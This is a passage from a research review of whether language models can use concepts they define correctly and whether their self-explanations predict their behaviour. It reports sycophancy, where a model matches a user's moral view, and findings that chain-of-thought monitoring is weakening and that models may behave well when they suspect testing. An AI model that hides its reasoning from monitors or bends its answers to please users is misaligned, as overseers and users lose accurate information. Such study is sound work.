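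Other evidence suggests that models can take a rule's purpose into account when applying it. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) used rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to stop pets disturbing customers. A quiet guide dog breaks only the wording of this rule, while a squawking parrot breaks only its purpose. The researchers wrote new cases after four models' training data ended and compared the models' judgements with those of 115 people. Both wording and purpose affected the judgements of models and people. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases than in the published ones, and all four models shifted in the same direction.

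The models can't have copied those answers, though the new cases closely resembled the published ones. GPT-4o, one of the four models, had failed on the rhyme and the triangle. Apparently it could apply an everyday rule about pets much as people do but was still unreliable with more technical concepts.

### Asking for more than a definition

Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a correct definition may be too little evidence of understanding. A teacher, for example, might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understands it. They therefore simulated stricter tests, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more classification questions correctly. They report that the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition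 alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, a gain they call modest.

However, ten right answers in a row is a strict standard. Someone who is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of meeting it. So 0.40 is not obviously a poor result, and four examples of use more than doubled the score.

The formal definition is stricter still. It requires f to equal f\* on every string, so one error in a thousand answers would count as potemkin understanding. People make occasional errors too, so a more useful definition would compare how often models and people err after passing the keystone.

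### Models that reject their own examples

A model that fails to use a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or its idea might vary from one occasion to another. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether each one was an example of the concept. For instance, a model might give "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme, a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds, and later answer that they are not one.

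Incoherence is the rate of disagreement, doubled so that 1 again means chance. The average was 0.22, meaning 11% of answers disagreed. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while o3-mini scored 0.03. On game theory, Claude scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as incorrect understanding. This fits GPT-4o and Claude better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself (it scored only 0.04 for incoherence) but misclassified about 24% of the examples labelled by experts. However, a model's own examples may be easier for it to judge than someone else's, since it can choose clear cases.

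They also built an automated procedure that needs no experts. A model that has answered an exam question correctly writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error, so that a model can't do well by approving everything. The same model then grades the answers.

In one example, a Claude model correctly identified second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. The answer was right, because the two share great-great-grandparents, but the model marked it wrong when grading it.

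The average failure rate was 0.62, or 31% before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. A disagreement shows that either the answer or the grade was wrong, and the count misses cases where the model approves its own bad answer. But not every error comes from a missing concept. A model might overlook a subtle mistake in an answer about something it understands. It might also have failed to insert a real mistake, and then the procedure counts a failure even though the model was right to approve the answer.

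A follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), shows why agreement isn't proof of understanding either. It reports 12 tests of this kind on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement averaged 0.89 with their own examples and 0.67 with their own non-examples. These averages correspond to an incoherence of 0.22, the same as in the first study, although the concepts were different.

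Mancoridis and Hitzig then looked at mistakes that doctors had confirmed in medical cases. The models that were more consistent overall tended to repeat more of those mistakes, even after allowing for their exam scores. The comparison covered only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. Still, it makes sense that consistency doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a model that approves everything it writes will approve its mistakes too. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

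### Newer models

The models in the first study date from 2024 and early 2025. Later studies used different tests, so they can't show exactly how much the original failure rates have changed. They show that the gap between knowing a concept and using it varies widely between models.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, wrote Korean exam questions that require the same knowledge but differ in how hard it is to apply. In the easier version, one rule is relevant and the solver has to judge whether the case meets its conditions. In the harder version, two or more rules compete and the solver has to decide which one governs. These are the scores for five of the eight models on questions built from the same 30 sources:

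| Model | One rule | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| A.X K1 | 51.7% | 21.7% |

With 30 sources, Claude's drop amounts to only three or four questions. But when the researchers supplied the relevant facts, accuracy on the full set of harder questions still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how the facts relate to each other raised every model's score by another 2.9 to 15.3 points, so missing knowledge wasn't the only problem.

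*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) found a similar spread in 400 scenarios about people's rights and circumstances. All 15 models scored higher on comprehending a situation than on reasoning about what it allowed the person to do. The gap was 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and between 28% and 37% for the four weakest models. A model graded the answers, and the two scores measure different things, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gap.

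### How much a good explanation tells a user

The case closest to everyday advice comes from law. China's Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021, but those laws generally still govern earlier events. A court that rules in 2023 on a guarantee signed in 2016 may therefore have to apply the old law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on real judgments of this kind.

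The models identified which version of the law a provision came from with an accuracy of 0.88 or more, and scored above 0.80 on multiple-choice questions about when each version applies. Yet on cases governed by the old law, all nine scored below 0.25 with thinking switched on or set to high effort, compared with over 0.70 on cases governed by the new law. The score also depends on choosing the right provisions, so it isn't simply the share of cases in which a model chose the right version. But both sets of cases were scored the same way, and most errors came from citing the new code where the old law applied.

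The heuristic "use the current law" works for most questions people ask. Hints about the timing of laws helped some models a lot, raising GPT-5.4's score from 0.237 to 0.416 at high effort. So these models had failed partly because they weren't using a rule they could state. Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed below 0.2 even with hints.

The figures from the first study allow a rough estimate of how strongly a correct definition indicates that a model can use a concept. The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. If using a concept means answering the ten further questions correctly, they could use 19% of those, so they could define but not use about 76% of all the concepts. If they could use none of the 5.8% they defined wrongly, they correctly defined 76 ÷ (76 + 6), or about 93%, of the concepts they couldn't use. A correct definition is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.93, or 1.08, times as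 likely when a model can use the concept as when it can't.

That estimate relies on a strict standard, and the 19% excludes models that did no better than chance. But even if models could use 80% of the concepts they defined correctly, the ratio would be at most 1.3 to 1. Nearly every definition was correct, so the testers could learn very little from a correct one.

The same applies to a user who asks a model to explain a rule before relying on its advice. A wrong explanation is a useful warning, but a correct one is weak evidence that the model will apply the rule correctly. Whether a correct explanation helps the user predict the model's other answers has to be tested separately. The user learns more by asking about two cases that should get different answers under the rule, such as a guarantee signed in 2016 and the same guarantee signed in 2022.

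## Explanations tested by the predictions they make

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that bacon is pork and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. Someone who took this as GPT-4's reason would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

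The explanation is a reasonable account of the rule, since religion does make pork uncommon in Morocco, but it is a poor self-explanation because GPT-4's next answer didn't follow from it.

Chen and colleagues used questions like the one about pork belly to measure counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation predicts a model's other answers. They had language models write ten altered questions for each explanation. Three people then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied, using common sense to fill gaps. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can. A question about pigs and chopsticks would be excluded if the explanation were "omnivores can eat meat," because that implies nothing about chopsticks.

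On the remaining questions, GPT-4 gave the implied answer 81.1% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained itself afterwards. These were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would be right about half the time. The measure does detect bad explanations. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had rejected, the figure fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

People also rated how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with how well the explanation predicted the model's answers (0.012, where 1 would be perfect). The raters agreed with each other much more (0.388), so noise in the ratings can't account for the result. A user can't tell from reading an explanation whether the model's answers will follow it.

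The figures of around 80% are hard to interpret without a baseline. An observer who saw only the BLT question and the answer "yes" might guess "yes" for pork belly too. Later researchers therefore had the observer predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it.

### Predicting the answer twice

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this design on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical question, a model reads a description of a patient and decides whether the patient has heart disease. An observer sees the description, the model's answer and a second patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. The observer predicts the model's answer for the second patient, then predicts it again after reading the model's explanation of its first answer. Five other language models served as observers.

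An explanation has less room to help when the observer already predicts well. The researchers therefore divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or one third. The explanation has removed a third of the observer's errors. A rise from 90% to 95% is smaller but gives a gain of one half. A negative gain means the explanation made the predictions worse.

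Across 7,000 pairs of questions, all 18 models had gains, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. These correspond to accuracy improvements of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. An observer who believed this would expect the same choice when the men and women changed places, but GPT-5.2 then swerved into the men, so the principle can't have decided both answers. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

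Some of the observers' errors occurred because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, not because of the explanations. Even an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8%. With the model's explanations, observers reached 35.6%, a little under half of that.

Language models may also use explanations differently from people. Hong and Roth ran the two-stage test with both human users and model judges in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Mayne and colleagues describe those results as positive too.

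### How much would have to change

An explanation can help an observer just by naming the fact that mattered, but it is harder to say how far that fact would have to change to change the answer. Suppose a model judges a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease. His doctor might ask what reading would have led it to say "low risk". In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models questions like this, then checked each reply by giving the model the changed case in a new conversation.

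When the models could propose any change, it nearly always altered their answer, including 97% of the time on a task about predicting income. But the changes were often so large that they revealed little. To turn a house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house the task allowed, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. o3 would have called that house expensive, but a buyer would learn nothing from the example about how o3 values houses.

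The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer. On the income task, the proposed change now worked only 36% of the time, usually because it was too small. In a separate test, o3 compared the sizes of changes perfectly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain this result, at least for that model. The researchers also read 30 samples of written reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1. The samples contained no attempts to predict the model's own answer, and often treated the decision as if another system had made it. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate on the house-price task only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

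These results are compatible with the positive ones from 2026. If a model explains that age drove its diagnosis, an observer can better predict its answer for a patient in a different age group, even if the model can't correctly identify the age at which its answer would change. But someone relying on the model's advice may need to know exactly where the answer changes. If the model tells a doctor that it would have answered "low risk" for a reading of 130, that may be false.

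### A function with misleading names

Both Mayne studies took their altered cases from tables of data. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) started instead with strange things models did in response to ordinary requests, and looked for the causes. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, has four steps.

1. *Sample.* The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. It answers each one 30 times.
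2. *Screen.* Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour.
3. *Investigate.* An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit it collects new answers, and a separate model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour still occurs.
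4. *Verify.* A judge, also a language model, checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which takes a random number that is at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers.

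When the agent renamed max and min to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other edits helped to narrow down the cause:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename both, to upper and lower | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
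| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The names don't affect what the function computes, so each renaming is a surface variant. Yet changing them almost eliminated the error. In most code, a function that takes a max and a min returns something between them. Gemma's answer would be right for those functions, which makes it a cached answer.

The other edits support this reading. "Upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, caused many errors too, so the cause isn't just the words "max" and "min". The rest of the script can't be responsible, because the error persisted without it. Gemma was able to work out the range, since it was right 97% of the time with "a" and "b". According to the agent's report, Gemma even traced the steps of the original function correctly before giving a range that contradicted them.

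A faithful self-explanation from Gemma would have been something like "I went by the names". Names are a bad reason for believing anything about a function, but a user who read that explanation would know to check the answer.

The agent's explanations can claim more than the evidence supports. For example, the agent reports having refuted the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug to stay helpful. But asking for bugs halved the error rate. Gemma may have been avoiding the subject, or the request may have made it check its work, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and they evaluate predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

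Tests that alter the input also face a general objection. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A single changed answer may therefore reveal little about the model's reasons. CHIVE partly addresses this by collecting 30 answers per prompt. For their final tests, CHIVE's researchers also had another agent redo each edit in its own way, and kept only the roughly 90% of cases where the effect was similar.

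### True and false claims about an edit

To test how well an observer can predict these effects, Karvonen and colleagues wrote claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims where the change fell in between.

For randomNum, renaming the parameters to a and b changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Showing the function on its own changed the rate by only about 6 points, so the claim about that edit would be false. Renaming the parameters to upper and lower changed it by about 30 points, which is too close to the borderline to use.

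The wide gap between the thresholds protects against chance differences between batches. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a measured change of 25 points could easily come from a true change of 35. The false claims are also reasonable guesses, because each comes from a hypothesis that the agent selected for testing.

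### Three tools for reading activations

An observer might predict better after reading the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the prompt, the model's answer and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. They repeated the test with one of three tools for reading the activations. An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features with short labels. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text.

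The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the observer rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Observer | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
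| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any observer, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Neither allowing more tool calls nor searching overnight for better prompts and settings changed the result. The result was also the same for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B. Members of the team had helped develop both the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

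The tools made predictions worse about as often as they made them better. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and replacing it there stopped Gemma from looking up xqc. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The observer concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

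The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. They stated the causal link for only 3 of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Less direct clues to the link were common, but they added almost nothing to what the observer could infer from the conversation.

The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something, such as a secret word. In those tests, an observer can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. In the randomNum case, the names are already in the prompt, and the observer needs to know whether the names caused the error.

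Karvonen and colleagues caution that the link may be present in the activations in a form these tools miss, or that finding it may require tracing the model's circuits. They also barred the observers from altering the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

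The test also stands in for harder problems. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit directly, so tools matter most where no clean edit exists, such as when finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested, without writing that down. Failure on the easier problem suggests failure on the harder one but doesn't prove it.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

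The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would have changed their behaviour. Both improved substantially on claims from investigations outside the training data. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, they came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations.

They also improved on a different kind of test. The researchers added a hint to a question, such as the user's opinion or a note that a professor favours one option, and asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. The correct reply was yes in half the cases. These accuracies follow from the published error rates:

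| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, and so was right half the time. Its improvement therefore came partly from learning to answer no. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak observers, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong observers.

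A model could get better at predicting itself by using information about its internal state that outsiders lack, which researchers call privileged access. Or it could learn about its own behaviour from examples, as an outsider would. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen, then on identical claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so they found no evidence of privileged access.

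*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reached a different conclusion. When its researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, the normalized gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They attribute the drop to privileged self-knowledge. Some of it could come from reasoning available only to the original model, but the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, showed a drop too.

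Self-knowledge therefore leaves most of the gain unexplained. The GPT-5 models' own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, and other models' explanations produced 31.7%, or 88% as much. The share was even higher in the other model families. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about short passages. Llama-3-8B's written reasoning raised an observer's accuracy by 24.0 points when the observer was predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting other models. Much of what an explanation provides is apparently information about the question, which would help to predict any competent model.

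The two studies may conflict because they used different kinds of question. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that with such varied behaviours, a model may need far more training before any private information gives it an advantage. They also note that other researchers did find privileged access with the same two models on questions with planted hints. Both models were small, so the result may not hold for larger ones. Even in the favourable study, the advantage was only a few points.

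### Planted hints and ordinary questions

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tried to make a model's visible reasoning more faithful. They added a hint to a question, then had a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict what it would answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to make the hint's influence clear, and they trained it further to favour the rewritten version.

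This training raised the observer's score by 35 points on questions with planted hints. The same kind of training added only 2 points on ordinary altered questions, such as one that asks for the least of something instead of the most. The two figures aren't on the same scale, because the score for hints combines how often the observer detects a hint's influence with how often it avoids false alarms, while the score for ordinary questions is plain accuracy. Both figures measure improvement from training, so they don't show how faithful the models were on either kind of question beforehand.

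Still, the contrast is large, and a planted hint is probably much easier to report because it is a single sentence with a known effect, and the model can mention it in one line. An ordinary answer may depend on several facts and associations. On two of the four sets of ordinary questions, the improvement came from more predictable answers, not from more informative reasoning. Training on one type of question didn't help with the other. Even among hints, training did little for those that warned against an option instead of recommending one.

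Most earlier research on faithfulness relied on planted hints, so good results there may give too favourable a picture of everyday explanations.

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman ate the last donut although her husband had said he was saving it. The user asked whether this was really a big deal and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion but justified "no" by calling the act minor. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate, that it would normally answer yes, and that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. It then answered no.

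The model gave the same answer both times, and agreeing with the user is a bad reason for a moral judgement. But the new explanation is faithful, because the model answers yes without the user's opinion. Hase and Potts trained the model only to report the influence of hints, not to ignore them. The BLT explanation, by contrast, gives a sound reason, but GPT-4's other answers didn't follow it. A faithful explanation is therefore evidence of causal understanding only if the reason it reports is also a good one.

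### What written reasoning leaves out

In Hong and Roth's test, reasoning that a model wrote before answering improved an observer's predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards improved them by only about 3 to 4. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two, using older models and different questions.

But the reasoning can omit or misstate the cause. Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. One prompt asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen chose it only 4 times in 30. Moving the show didn't change how famous it was, so fame can't have been the main cause.

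Another prompt asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. Qwen portrayed him as a peacemaker in 29 of 30 answers. With a fictional name in place of Wilson's, that fell to 3 of 30, so what Qwen had learned about the real Wilson had overridden the request. In 27 of the 30 original answers, the reasoning didn't discuss how to portray Wilson. It contained no false statements about him, but it also gave no sign of how the answer would portray him.

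This problem may grow as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, can also give them more control over what they write. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

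Experiments on the prompt avoid this difficulty because they don't rely on what a model writes about itself. The evidence that the names misled Gemma about randomNum came from changing the names and counting the errors.

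## Orbits predicted without the law of gravity

Changing a prompt can show what one answer depended on. Another test for causal understanding is to teach a model a new task that would be easy if it knew the cause, and see how it extrapolates from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a model trained on the paths of planets.

The idea comes from the history of astronomy. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His laws predict a planet's position very well, but they give no cause for its motion and don't apply to other problems. Isaac Newton later supplied the cause with his law of gravitation:

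F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Newton's law of gravity is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Kepler's elliptical orbits and the tides both follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion. A model that predicts orbits well might have learned Newton's law or only regularities like Kepler's, and we can't tell which from its predictions alone.

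Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. They trained a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

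### The inductive bias probe

Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some over others. This tendency is its inductive bias. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules based on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. These quantities make up the state of the system, which determines what happens next. The inductive bias probe tests for this preference in five steps.

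1. Choose the state that the model is supposed to have learned.
2. Make many small datasets, each with a different output that depends only on the state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Have every copy predict the output for new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions.

The probe doesn't score the predictions as right or wrong, because several rules may fit the same small dataset.

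The simplest case in the study is a row of five squares. A counter starts on square 1 and moves left, moves right or stays put. Both "right" and "right, right, left" take it to square 2. Each dataset randomly labels every square 0 or 1, so a model that tracks the counter's position should give both sequences the same label.

Let φ(x) be the square that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the label predicted by a copy of the model. Over many datasets and pairs of sequences, the probe measures two things:

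- *Respecting state:* P(m(x) = m(y), given φ(x) = φ(y))
- *Distinguishing state:* 1 − P(m(x) = m(y), given φ(x) ≠ φ(y))

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A good model needs to score high on both, because a model that predicts 1 for every input respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish states at all, while a model that guesses at random does the reverse.

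Orbits have continuous states, so the probe measures how close two predictions are. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples, where each output was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. For two inputs x and y, the similarity of the predictions is

similarity(x, y) = −average of (m(x) − m(y))² over the 100 copies

The researchers calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. If the transformer extrapolated from Newton's state, its similarities would match the oracle's, but they were far apart. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

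### The formulas that came out

The researchers then trained the model to predict the force on a planet, which follows directly from the state. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the rest poorly.

Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. In the results below, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

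| Formula fitted to the model's predictions | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| F ∝ (sin(1 ÷ sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m₂) | Apart from a wobble, the force grows with distance and shrinks as the star gets heavier |
| F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | Distance and the star's mass make no difference |
| F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 ÷ m₁)) | Distance and the star's mass make no difference |
| F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | The force rises and falls in waves as distance increases |
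| F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) | Distance and the planet's mass make no difference |

The second formula always gives a value between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force it allows is less than twice the weakest. The simulated orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. By Newton's law, moving a planet from the smallest orbit to the largest would weaken the force by a factor of 140², or 19,600.

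The oracle shows that the task was feasible. For each new position, it found the two known cases with the most similar states and used their forces. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues may read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, the five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and one trained model made all the predictions. The formulas probably differ because no short formula fits those predictions well, not because the model switches between laws. Either way, its predictions don't follow Newton's law.

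The team also trained a model on systems of just two bodies with similar masses. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁ ÷ eʳ. The force at least weakens with distance, but at the wrong rate, and the second mass is missing.

### A row of squares and a board game

The probe gave better results on the row of squares, especially when there were only a few, than on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. These are the scores for two of the five kinds of network, with and without earlier training on sequences of moves. The LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

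| Network and task | Respects state: without → with | Distinguishes state: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, five squares | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, five squares | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 |
| LSTM, Othello | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |

The Othello transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but training on 20 million games had lowered one of its two probe scores and had not improved the other. The model seems to have grouped boards by the moves they allow. Its score for distinguishing boards was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. This heuristic works well for predicting legal moves, since boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for that purpose.

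But the earlier training did help with some new tasks. When trained to identify which player had more pieces on the board, the transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without the earlier training. A model with a low probe score can therefore still have learned something useful about the state.

Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores do better on three such tasks. They combine the two scores into one ratio, the first divided by 1 minus the second, and report its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating these from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives nearly the same values but negative, meaning that networks with higher ratios did worse. One reason is that the ratio can be high for predictions that are close to random. An untrained network with scores of 0.23 and 0.99 had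 by far the highest ratio and was among the least accurate. The correlations stay negative even without that network, so these results don't support using the ratio to predict how well a model will transfer.

### Three general-purpose models

Language models that can state Newton's law may not use it. Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five simulated solar systems. They couldn't retrain these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each system, the prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and the model had to predict the strength at the others. Vafa and colleagues told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the values they had to predict were forces.

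Most of the predictions were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* lists the fitted formulas, none of which includes distance: F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and F ∝ 1 ÷ (m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

But the formulas are weak evidence. In the prompt printed in the paper, the planet moves only about 5% closer to its star over the sequence, so the true force rises by only about 11%. If the other systems are similar, most of the variation in force is between systems, and with only five systems, a formula containing a single mass could fit by chance.

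*NewtonBench* (2025) is a larger test of general-purpose models. Its 324 tasks, from 12 areas of physics, alter the familiar laws so that a model can't recall them. The model has to discover the altered law by running simulated experiments. Eleven models showed an ability to do this that the paper calls "clear but fragile".

### Whether further training hid the law

Further training changes a model, so it may damage the knowledge it is meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment but left the trained model unchanged and estimated the force with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations. On 50 test sets outside the range of the original training, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After they retrained the whole model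 to predict forces, the correlation was 0.05.

A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model's processing had made the force easier to read. Retraining weakened the information about speed and distance in the later layers but preserved the information about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow retraining data, in which the star always had the mass of our Sun.

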